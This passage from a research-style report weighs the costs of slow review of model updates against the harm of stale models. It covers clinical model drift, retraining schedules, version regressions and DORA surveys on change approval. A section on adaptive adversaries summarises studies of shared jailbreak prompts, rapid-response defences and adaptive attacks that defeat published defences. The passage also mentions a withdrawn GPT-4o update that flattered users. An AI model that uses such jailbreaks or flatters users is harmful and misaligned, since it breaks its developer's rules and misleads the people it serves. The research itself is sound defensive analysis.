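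Feng also replayed real data. Without updates, the average loss of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years, by which time it did no better than abstaining. Approving every quarterly retraining gave an average loss of 0.075, and learning to approve gave about 0.08. The drift was slow, probably partly because dates in the dataset had been randomly shifted. Drift was clearer in a model that predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews. Its average error rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15 when it was left unchanged from January 2008.

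Feng concludes that keeping the first approved model locked "is not safe either" because of drift. None of the policies in the study, including locking, is necessarily safe without the option to abstain. Abstaining may be burdensome in practice. A fixed cost per referral assumes that doctors have time for every patient the model declines to assess, but a shortage of doctors' time may be why a hospital bought the model.

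### When frequent retraining pays

Other researchers replay historical data under different retraining schedules. They usually deploy each retrained model without review, so their results measure staleness but provide little evidence about faulty updates.

Retraining helps only if the change affects the cases a model has to judge. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give the example of an estate agent whose customers ask about mansions. If only the prices of studio flats have changed, retraining will hardly improve the answers. Their algorithm, CARA, checks for recent errors on cases similar to those users are asking about. One version retrains the model when the estimated loss passes a threshold learned from past data.

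This version was compared with never retraining and with ADWIN, a standard drift detector that ignores the cost of retraining. The figures are averages over a range of retraining costs.

| Prediction task | Never retrain | CARA | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price rises or falls | 64% correct | 68%, 2 retrainings | 72%, 20 retrainings |
| Flight delays | 54% | 60%, 28 retrainings | 62%, 24 retrainings |
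| Type of forest | 53% | 66%, 17 retrainings | 80%, 43 retrainings |

On the electricity price data, 18 extra retrainings raised accuracy by only four points. On the forest data, 26 extra retrainings raised it by 14 points, but that dataset describes places, so its "drift" may not resemble change over time.

Regol and colleagues, who criticise CARA for assuming that the data distribution is almost constant, also used electricity prices. When retraining once cost a tenth as much as getting every prediction wrong for one period, the best schedule in hindsight retrained the model 5.6 times on average, and the model was right 83% of the time. When the cost rose to nine-tenths, the best schedule never retrained the model, and accuracy was 66%. They mention extensive validation in high-stakes settings as one reason for a high cost. If a review requirement caused such an increase, users would get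 a model that was 17 percentage points less accurate.

Much of that benefit depends on good timing. Regol and colleagues' method, which must forecast future performance, retrained 2.5 times in the low-cost case and reached 75%. A team that updates often but at the wrong times may gain much less than in the hindsight results.

Frequent retraining does little to improve retail sales forecasts. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten forecasting methods on more than 43,000 sales series from Walmart and online sellers, with schedules ranging from weekly retraining to none for a year. For most methods, going a year without retraining raised the error in predicted sales by less than 5%. On the Walmart data, the error in predicting the range of likely sales rose more, by up to 5–6%. On the online sales data, retraining somewhat less often than weekly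 improved accuracy. Monthly retraining often cut computing time by about 75%.

Zanotti attributes these results to stable demand and warns that they may not hold where trends change. The models also take recent sales as inputs, so they can respond to new conditions without retraining. A model that reads a single medical scan has no comparable input.

### Late and misleading outcomes

All these methods require the right answers, which researchers call labels. Sun and colleagues can generate as many labelled cases as they need, because they decide the right answer before simulating each study. Shops learn their sales figures almost at once. Feng's method assumes that correct labels for a representative sample of patients arrive at every step.

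Medical labels can take much longer. While waiting for them, hospitals can monitor a model's inputs, as Feng and colleagues suggest, but this doesn't show whether the model's predictions are still right. Feng, Emerson and Simon describe a blood test for cancer whose developer, GRAIL, was checking results against diagnoses made within 30 months. A company that proposed monthly updates to such a test could have 30 versions waiting for complete results. The approval rule would have to delay them all or rely on incomplete evidence.

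An approval rule may also approve a worse update, because a patient saved by an alert looks like a false alarm in the records. In an invented example, 100 patients will die unless an emergency team intervenes. The current model flags 60 of them, and the team saves half of those, so the hospital records 70 deaths. The model had flagged 30 of the 70 patients who died, so its sensitivity appears to be 43% when it is 60%.

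Suppose the company tests an update silently on the same patients. The update would have flagged 54 of the original 100, of whom the current model flagged 30 and missed 24. Half of those 30 survived because of the current model's alerts, so the update appears to have caught 39 of the 70 recorded deaths, or 56%. It therefore looks 13 points better than the current model, although it is actually six points worse. Even the strict rule could approve it, and testing on more patients would not help, because their records would have the same bias. A reviewer who asked which patients the emergency team had treated could discover the problem.

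## Measurements over time: models left unchanged and models updated

Whether heavier review does more harm than good depends on how much models degrade when left unchanged and how often updates break something. Researchers have measured both risks by tracking unchanged models over time and comparing new versions with the ones they replaced.

Many of these studies report two properties of a model, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people by risk, usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that predicts deaths, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. If a well-calibrated model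 gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of death, about 20 of them die.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, explain that calibration matters even when a model ranks patients well. For example, if doctors suggest a biopsy whenever the estimated risk of serious prostate cancer is at least 10%, a model that overestimates the risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

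### How many models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets and found that 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse with age. In each of thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a later date, and divided its new error by its original error.

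The 91% figure is less general than it looks because 15 of the 32 datasets cover flight delays at American airports and 11 cover share prices. It also doesn't show how much worse the models became, and the paper gives no average.

The models aged in different ways. Some stayed accurate for years. Others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly, although the researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear model remained accurate. In other cases, the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, so a team that monitored only the average error would miss the problem.

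When a model fails suddenly, the harm from a slow review depends on when the review starts. If a model works for a year and then breaks down, a six-month review does users no harm if it starts at launch, but would be very harmful if it started in the eleventh month.

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) gives a much lower figure for medicine. It covers 1,010 prediction tasks, using insurance records from 2015 to 2020, mostly for patients in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. A task counted as shifted if a model from an earlier period no longer predicted the outcome best. Only 9.7% of tasks had shifted for the population as a whole, but 93% had for some group of patients. A detectable shift may be too small to affect anyone's care, but a hospital that checks only overall accuracy could easily miss that its model has become outdated for some patients.

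### Hospital models lose calibration first

Hospital models usually still rank patients well by risk after the percentages they predict have become wrong. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven types of model that predicted kidney injury and death among patients in US veterans' hospitals. According to Van Calster and colleagues' summary of the kidney results, the models were built on admissions from 2003 and tested on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed at about 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk, partly because kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%.

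Davis found that neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees) kept their calibration better than regression models did. Other studies found the opposite. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated and more complex models did not. A developer therefore can't rely on any one type of model to stay well calibrated.

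The best-documented case of calibration drift is EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers used data from 128 centres in eight European countries, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. Surgery and aftercare then improved, but the score was still based on the old death rates. The table combines data that Van Calster and colleagues report on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland with figures from *Cardiac surgery in older patients*.

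| Patients | Period | Predicted deaths, start to end | Actual deaths, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2001–2011 | 5.6% to 7.6% | 4.1% to 2.8% |
| Aged 70–79 | 2002–2016 | 7.9% to 10.6% | 5.1% to 3.0% |
| Aged 80 and over | 2002–2016 | 14.2% to 15.0% | 8.9% to 4.4% |

The predictions rose because the patients were changing. For example, they were older on average, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. The score's ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic decline, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85.

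Hospitals also used EuroSCORE to judge surgical results by comparing the number of patients who died with the number the score predicted. This made results look better than they were. By 2011, a surgical unit with patients of average risk but twice the average death rate would have lost 5.6% of its patients. The score would have predicted 7.6%, so the unit would have appeared to be doing well.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models at hospitals in Western Australia. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used information recorded when children arrived at an emergency department to predict how many would need a bed. From 2019 to 2024, the AUROC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 to 0.799. Its average error rose from 2.7 to 10.6 beds a day, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children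 a day. In 2024, the error of a model retrained every week was 1.8 beds a day. Most of the drift came after January 2022, when the state had its first large wave of COVID-19.

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at a general hospital. They trained a model on arrivals from 2016 and 2017 and applied it to the next six years. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than in the original data, but its predictions were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining twice a year cut the error to 4.0 beds, and retraining four times a year did no better.

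The bed error rose over the six years even in the retrained versions. Each new version was trained on all the data collected so far, so recent changes may have had too little influence. A model can still be partly out of date even when it is updated promptly.

### Models that hardly aged

The performance of other hospital models changed very little. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models that predict sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. They trained the models on older records and followed them until 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly between years for any of the three conditions, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to reduce the models' estimated usefulness for clinical decisions.

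These results cover only a few years, and sepsis and delirium each affected about 1% to 2% of patients, which makes modest changes harder to detect. Some of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a company that sells hospital software. The study is still useful evidence that not every hospital model failed during the pandemic.

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* covers a longer period, with ten models each trained on one year of Hong Kong data from 2008 to 2017 and all tested on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUROC, 0.881, so a five-year-old model ranked these patients as well as the newest one.

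EuroSCORE's successor, EuroSCORE II, has also been fairly stable. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023) followed it through 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. The share of operations planned in advance fell from 75% to 54%, yet the score's performance did not change substantially. It overestimated deaths from 2013 onward, though someone evaluating the score only in 2019 might have attributed the error to its age.

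Models used in the same hospital can also lose accuracy at different rates. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 at a Boston hospital and tested them on patients from 2017–2019. The AUROC for predicting sepsis fell by 0.09. Among 100 patients, of whom 11 developed sepsis, the old model would miss about one more case than doctors would expect from its original results. The AUROC changed less for predicting deaths and the need for a ventilator.

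### Training a model to resist drift

If developers could build models that resisted drift, slow reviews would matter less. Guo and colleagues tried several methods for building such models. Most of these methods look for patterns that hold in every period of the training data, in the hope that they will continue to hold. None was consistently better than ordinary training.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 methods on five datasets, including medical records, news headlines and satellite images. On average, performance was 20% lower on data from later periods than on data from the training period, and no method closed the gap.

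Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops in performance, so the 20% figure does not estimate how much a typical model ages. Some of the gaps in time were also far longer than any normal delay to an update. In one task, models learned to identify the sex of pupils in American school portraits from before 1970 and were then tested on later ones, taken up to 2013.

Neither study shows that retraining is useless, and in Guo and colleagues' study newer data helped where the special training methods did not. Training ordinary models on data up to 2016 instead of 2010 raised their AUROC in 2017–2019 by as much as 0.049, though it was still up to 0.071 lower than that of models trained on 2017–2019 data. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* reports better results from first training a large model on unlabelled health records,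 so better design may still slow ageing.

### Sudden changes

An organisation can make its own model obsolete by changing its operations. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predicted which callers would hang up before anyone answered. The centre then changed its staffing and combined its agents' skills, and fewer callers hung up. Basic models trained before the change had an AUROC of only 0.32 to 0.38 on later calls, which is worse than guessing. The callers they ranked as most likely to hang up were often the least likely to do so. The best models trained on newer data scored 0.72 to 0.77. An older model that also used information about current operations reached 0.715, so better inputs offset much of the disadvantage of being older.

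Feng and colleagues note that hospitals can anticipate some shifts, such as those caused by a new hospital-wide policy. A team could prepare an update before the policy begins but could not fully test it, because the data needed would not exist yet. A rule that required complete evidence before release would keep the old model in use during the weeks when it was most likely to be wrong.

Small samples can make a sudden drop in performance look more certain than it is. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*, a model of drug-resistant infections had an AUROC of 0.924 on data from 2020–2023 and 0.586 on data from 2024. The share of infections that resisted every drug had halved, so some loss of performance is plausible. But the 2024 test included only 60 cases, and the margin of error for its AUROC ran from slightly below 0.5, which is equivalent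 to guessing, to about 0.70.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model performs worse because time has passed or because it is being used in a different place. A widely used sepsis model from the health software company Epic, built on data from 2013–2015, performed worse than expected at Michigan Medicine in 2018–2019 and produced many false alarms. The model was several years old by then, but it might have performed poorly on that hospital system's patients even when it was new.

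### Adversaries who adapt

Fraudsters, malware authors and people who misuse chatbots adapt to whatever blocks them, so a detector's success can cause it to go out of date. Hospital models differ in this respect because patients don't change their symptoms to deceive them.

Tests that ignore time can hide this. Some researchers reported almost perfect results for Android malware detectors. Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) argued in *TESSERACT* that many such results were inflated, partly because the detectors had learned from apps newer than some of the test apps. In real use, a detector can't learn from future malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues put the data in chronological order, the detectors got worse as the test apps became newer.

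People share jailbreaks online, which are prompts that get a language model to break its developer's rules. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected jailbreaks from websites and chat groups and tested them on the versions of ChatGPT then in use. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. Anyone, including the developer, could have found that prompt during that time.

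Fast updates can close such gaps. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) let defensive systems adapt to one example of each type of jailbreak. The best system cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of less familiar variants by a factor of more than 15. If such a filter had to wait three months for approval, attackers could keep using a jailbreak that the developer already knew how to block.

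Faster updates alone don't solve the problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although their developers had usually reported failure rates close to zero. The results differed because the original tests used attacks that were too weak, not because the defences had become stale. A reviewer who tried to break the defences might have discovered this before release, while one who reran the developers' tests would have approved them.

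### Language models and their training dates

A language model learns about the world from text collected up to a certain date. Yao et al. cite research by Lazaridou et al., who found that language models were worse at predicting text written after their training period, and that the gap in performance grew over time.

Developers can partly avoid this by letting the model search the web. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, found that adding search results to the prompt greatly improved language models' answers to questions whose answers change. Search lets a model give current facts without a new version, much as recent sales figures helped retailers' forecasting models adapt without retraining. But search does not repair a weak safety filter or teach the model to write better code.

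A chatbot with up-to-date facts can still be stale if its developer has an unreleased version that is more capable or better behaved. How much users lose depends on whether the new version is better for what they do.

### What updates break

EuroSCORE II was a major update to a clearly outdated model, but its benefits were uneven. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* compared it with two forms of the old score on 2,296 patients at one Dutch hospital between 2012 and 2014. EuroSCORE II had an AUROC of 0.871, against 0.840 and 0.761 for the old forms. But it seemed to underestimate deaths, with a median predicted risk of 1.6% when 2.4% of patients died. Comparing the median with the death rate exaggerates the error, because a few very sick patients can pull the average risk well above the median.

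The national study by van Dijk and colleagues found the opposite error, with EuroSCORE II overestimating deaths. They suggest the results may differ because the single hospital was only a subset of their data. A reviewer relying on that hospital's results might have asked the developers to raise predictions that were already too high nationally.

The update, EuroSCORE II, also failed to improve predictions for some of the patients who most needed it to. Senanayake, Menon and colleagues (2013) found this in patients at two European centres who had at least a 10% risk of death according to the old score.

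Machine-learning researchers study a more detailed form of regression called a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the new one in 93. The update may have corrected three errors and caused none, or corrected eight and caused five. Average accuracy is 93% either way, but in the second case five people get a wrong answer where the old version would have given them a right one.

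Negative flips are common. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie et al., 2021) found them across the tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) showed that developers can reduce them in image classifiers by training the new version to agree with the old one, especially where the old one was right. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) found that newer versions of language models failed on some cases that older ones had handled correctly, even when both were adapted to the same tasks with the same training procedure. A method for keeping the versions compatible cut these failures by up to 40%.

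Negative flips can do more harm when users have learned to rely on a model. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) found that a more accurate version can reduce the joint performance of a person and a model. Users learn where the old version is reliable and stop checking its answers there. If the new version makes errors in those places, users are likely to miss them. Comparing the two versions only on average accuracy would not reveal this problem.

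The best-known measurements of regressions in a chatbot come from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

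Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed the interpretation. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without being able to recognise primes. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly changed its default guess. In the programming test, the June version's answers did not run as written because it put formatting marks around the code. The test did not check whether the code itself was correct.

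Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the prime-number test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer, while GPT-3.5 improved. GPT-4 did improve on questions that required several steps of research. Overall, each model got better at some tasks and worse at others.

The dispute depends partly on whether a regression means losing an ability or changing a behaviour. If a company's software passes GPT-4's code directly to another program, new formatting marks can cause a failure even when the code is correct. The company could catch this in minutes with a simple test if it knew an update was coming. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, point out that providers may update models without notice and retire old versions. Customers can't rely on freezing the model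 to avoid regressions, because the provider decides how long the old version remains available.

These studies compare answers that are easy to score, so they can miss changes in how a model talks to users, such as the excessive flattery in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. They also rarely estimate how much harm each wrong answer causes, so their regression rates aren't enough on their own to calculate net risk.

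The study of the children's emergency department allows a limited comparison of the two risks, because the simulated team put every retrained version into use without review. Retraining every three months gave a median error of 2.5 beds, compared with 2.6 for retraining every six months. But its average error was higher, at 3.7 beds compared with 3.5, because the errors were extremely large in some weeks. Those weeks may have occurred because a poor version stayed in use until the next retraining. Checking each version before release might have prevented this, and so might monthly retraining, which had an average error of 2.7 beds.

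### How fast different uses drift

A few months' delay usually does little to worsen how well a model ranks patients. In Hong Kong, the AUROC of the model trained on 2008 data was only 0.027 lower than that of the model trained on 2017 data, or about 0.003 for each year of age. The losses for sepsis in Boston and for admissions at the children's hospital were about 0.01 a year. The effect of a six-month review would be hard to notice in any of these figures, unless the review coincided with a sudden change such as the arrival of COVID-19.

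Calibration can drift faster. EuroSCORE's predictions went from 1.4 to 2.7 times the actual death rate in ten years, so the ratio grew by about 7% a year. At that rate, a six-month review of a corrected version would have let the ratio grow by another 3% or 4%, while leaving the score unchanged for a decade nearly doubled it. In slow-moving uses like this one, heavy review would do much more harm by discouraging people from proposing updates than by delaying any single update. Recalibration could also have corrected much of the error.

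There is much less time to review updates to call-centre models and safety filters. A staffing change can ruin a call-centre model's predictions as soon as it takes effect, and a jailbreak can spread online within days. A six-month review would take longer than some of the updates would stay useful.

These studies do not establish that review keeps models out of date. Most of the ageing models in them existed only in simulations on past data, where no regulator or committee could have delayed an update. EuroSCORE was in real use, but van Dijk and colleagues offer a simpler reason why such models age: people generally use them for many years without checking whether they still work.

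## Surveys: change approval and failure rates in software teams

Evidence from ordinary software bears more directly on the effects of review, because some companies require a committee outside the team making them to approve changes to live systems, and others don't. This committee is usually a change advisory board. The longest-running comparison of these companies comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that joined Google Cloud in 2018. DevOps is a movement to have developers and operations staff work closely together and release small changes often.

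### How DORA measures a team

DORA surveys people who build and run software. In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), four questions measure how well a team delivers changes to its main application:

- How often does it release changes?
- How long does a finished change take to reach users?
- How long does it take to restore service after an incident?
- What share of changes degrade the service and need a fix? (This is the change failure rate.)

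Respondents choose from ranges, which DORA converts to scores from 1 to 6, with 6 the best. For example, a change failure rate of 0–15% scores 6 and 76–100% scores 1. For topics such as the approval process, respondents rate a set of statements, and DORA checks that the ratings correlate before combining them into one scale.

Cluster analysis, a statistical method, then groups respondents with similar scores on the four questions. In 2019 the "elite" group, 20% of respondents, typically released several times a day and restored service within an hour. The "low performers", 12% of respondents, released between once a month and once every six months, took between a week and a month to restore service, and had a change failure rate of 46–60%.

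### The 2019 result

In the 2019 survey of almost 1,000 people, respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. If half of the respondents worked under such a rule, about 17% of that half would have been low performers, compared with 7% of the other half.

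Low performers are slow as well as unreliable, so the 2.6 figure could partly reflect the time that approval takes. When DORA looked at failures separately, it found no evidence that formal approval went with a lower change failure rate. Its data also supported the hypothesis that more approvals lead to a slower process and to larger, less frequent releases, which then fail more often. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers, so confusion about the rules may explain some of the poor performance associated with formal approval.

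If approval leads to larger releases that fail more often, organisations with formal approval should have more failures overall unless approval also prevents some. Boards may catch some bad changes but lose the benefit because teams batch their work. DORA's discussion includes no estimate of how large the effect of batching was, so this is a guess.

It is also unclear how well the survey measured batch size. *A Taxonomy of Software Delivery Performance Profiles* (Forsgren, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020), a paper by several DORA researchers, used release frequency as a substitute for batch size because the size of a software change is hard to measure. If the 2019 analysis did the same, it showed only that releases were less frequent, and their larger size was an assumption.

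### What earlier surveys found

The 2019 report confusingly says that earlier research found heavy approval to be "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means organisations with heavy approval had fewer failures.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), a survey of more than 9,200 people, found that outside approval made releases much slower and less frequent, had no impact on the time to restore service, and had only a "negligible effect on reducing failed changes". It found no specific practice that correlated strongly with the change failure rate. Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that the researchers left that rate out of their overall performance measure because it did not correlate significantly with the other three metrics.

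The odd 2019 sentence may result from the scoring, in which 6 is the best score, so a practice that goes with more failures has a negative correlation with the failure score. The book *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, seems to use the same convention. A passage from the book, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, describes outside approval as negatively correlated with lead time, which would literally mean that approval got changes to users sooner. But the book reports no correlation between outside approval and the change failure rate, so the 2019 sentence is misleading on either reading.

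The book, which draws on surveys from 2014 to 2017, links outside approval to slower recovery from incidents. It concludes that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on the book, reports that teams did better with peer review or no approval process, and worse if an outside body approved every change. It reports no significant correlation between performance and requiring approval only for high-risk changes.

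That last result matters for AI because a company or regulator could send only the riskiest updates to outside reviewers. The surveys don't clearly show whether this works. The 2019 question also concerned approval for "significant changes", yet such approval was associated with low performance.

### Cautious teams

DORA's 2018 survey report, also called *Accelerate* (DORA, 2018), found that about 5% of teams released rarely and used the extra time for testing, as supporters of heavy review recommend. DORA calls these teams "misguided performers", but their changes failed less often than those of low performers.

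The table estimates failures per year by multiplying the midpoints of the ranges that DORA reports.

| Group | Releases a year | Change failure rate | Failures a year | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 1,460 | 0–15% | 110 | Under an hour |
| Medium | 32 | 0–15% | 2.4 | Under a day |
| Low | 32 | 46–60% | 17 | A week to a month |
| Cautious | 7 | 16–30% | 1.6 | One to six months |

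The cautious teams had the fewest failures a year, but each failure took at least a month to resolve. The elite teams had about 70 times as many, but would have spent less than five days a year restoring service. DORA notes that customers of the cautious teams may get a working service back within hours or days while engineers continue repairs, so the months in the table overstate the harm to users.

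Release frequency alone can't explain these results. Medium and low performers released about equally often, but the low performers had about seven times as many failures. Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report* also found that low performers were releasing faster than in the previous year but reported more failures and slower recovery. The researchers suspected that pressure to release faster had led these teams to neglect quality. A company that removes its change approval board and changes nothing else might also release faster but have more failures and recover more slowly.

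### Evasion and urgent fixes

Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), a separate survey of more than 2,400 people, gives more detail on how companies handle approval. It describes "orthodox" approval, in which a committee and several levels of management approve changes, teams can make changes only at set times, and the person who requests a change can't carry it out. Respondents fell into four groups:

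| Group | Orthodox approval | Automated testing and release | Success in making changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationally mature | High | High | Low |
| Governance-focused | High | Low | Very low |
| Engineering-driven | Low | High | Highest |
| Ad hoc | Low | Low | Good |

The last column combines the change failure rate with how often teams release. Both groups with heavy approval did badly, even the one with plenty of automation. But the companies in the ad hoc group were mostly small, while 40% of respondents in the governance-focused group worked at companies with more than 5,000 employees. Larger companies may have more complicated systems, which are harder to change safely under any approval process.

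In the report, companies with high levels of orthodox approval were nine times as likely to have a very inefficient process as those with low levels (83% against 9%). This comparison is less informative than it looks because the researchers counted a process as more efficient if it needed only one approval and had a waiting period of less than two weeks. A process with several layers of approval would score badly even if it prevented many failures.

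The survey also offers evidence that teams evade review. In the operationally mature companies, approvers often approved changes without proper consideration, and teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. Yet people at these companies had more confidence in their process than any other group. Heavy approval doesn't always lead to evasion, though. The governance-focused companies had it too, and their staff tended to follow the rules.

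Heavy approval did not prevent urgent repairs. Among companies that had adopted DevOps practices most fully, 14% of the operationally mature ones could release an ordinary change within a day, compared with 38% of the engineering-driven ones. But 75% of the operationally mature companies could fix a critical security flaw within a day, compared with 60% of the engineering-driven ones. An AI company with a similar process might fix a jailbreak quickly while a routine recalibration waited.

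### AI-assisted coding

AI coding tools have greatly increased the number of changes that teams can propose, and DORA has tracked the effects since 2024. That year it estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput (how quickly and how often teams release changes) and a 7.2% fall in stability, as TechTarget reported. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. DORA now measures instability by the change failure rate and how often teams make unplanned releases to deal with incidents.

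Google Cloud attributes the instability to more changes reaching teams that lack strong automated tests and quick feedback. Batch size may also contribute. In *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, a summary of the 2025 report, Sev (2026) notes that AI makes it tempting to submit huge blocks of code at once, while teams that work in small batches have less friction and better products.

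These findings complicate the case against review. Teams are releasing faster but having more failures, so speed and stability don't always improve together. According to the DevOps Paradox podcast's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on the returns from AI-assisted coding lists weak review among the conditions under which AI makes an organisation's problems worse.

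Reviewers are also struggling to keep up. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the software company JetBrains in which teams described pressure on their reviews and concerns about reliability. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes merged each month at Spotify more than doubled and that the company re-examined its quality controls. In Reinertsen's queueing model, if a reviewer who was busy 45% of the time got twice as much work, a review that takes one week of work would go from just under two weeks, including the wait, to ten. An approval process that caused little delay could therefore start to cause long delays even if its rules stayed the same.

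### Did the boards cause the results?

The most serious objection is that companies may add boards because their releases keep failing. Suppose companies without a board have a failure rate of 20%, and others add a board when their rate reaches 30%. If the boards bring the rate down to 20%, a survey will find no difference between the two groups, even though the boards prevented a third of the failures.

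DORA agrees that companies often respond to failures by adding approvals. In its current guidance on change approval, it argues that this creates a vicious cycle, because approvals lead to longer waits and larger releases, which make the problems worse. That may be true, but a one-time survey can't show whether the board or the failures came first. Researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after they added or removed a board. The finding that boards slow teams down is more secure, because waiting for a committee's approval directly delays a change.

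A second problem is that respondents report their own failures. The people who find approval frustrating also estimate how often changes fail, and their frustration may colour their answers about both. Forsgren and colleagues ran two statistical checks for this kind of bias on an earlier survey and concluded that it was unlikely to have affected their results, but their performance measure did not include the change failure rate. Records of individual changes, such as those the UK's financial regulator studied, depend less on memory.

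The ranges in the questionnaire may hide some of the benefits of review. If a board cut a team's failure rate from 14% to 2%, the team would still give the same answer, 0–15%. In 2019 this was the typical answer in the elite, high and medium groups, which made up 87% of respondents. A brief slowdown and a disastrous loss of data also each count as one failure, so a board that prevented only the rare disasters would appear to have almost no effect.

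Some of the organisations behind the surveys have a commercial interest in lighter approval. Puppet and CircleCI sell tools for automating software work, and IT Revolution's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) lists GitHub and GitLab, which sell tools for developing and releasing software, among DORA's 2025 partners. DORA also recruits respondents through mailing lists and social media and asks them to invite others, so its sample probably over-represents people who already favour DevOps. But the researchers have also published results that don't suit their backers. DORA has reported for two years running that AI adoption goes with less stable software, even though Google, one of its backers, sells AI coding tools.

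Even if approval boards do little for ordinary software, review may do more for AI models, because their faults can take longer to appear. Releasing and repairing quickly is safe only if the team notices what has gone wrong. A team knows within minutes if a release crashes its website, but a cancer test that misses more tumours after an update may keep running normally for years, and nobody would record a failed change.

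Some AI faults show up at once, such as the formatting marks that stopped GPT-4's code from running. A change advisory board might not catch the ones that take longer to appear. DORA warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and a committee that spends a few minutes on each request is unlikely to find a fault that appears only in one group of patients. A specialist who tests the model on those patients might find it, but these surveys did not measure that kind of review separately.

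## Change records: release size, patch delay and incidents

Many companies log each change to their live systems and each incident that follows, so researchers can calculate failure rates from these logs instead of surveying staff.

### Changes at British financial firms

In February 2021 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Implementing Technology Change*, a review of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. The review also drew on questionnaires and industry workshops, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA found that failed changes caused about a quarter of high-severity incidents. They caused only 7.4% of all incidents that affected customers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). Failed changes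 therefore tend to do more damage than other faults.

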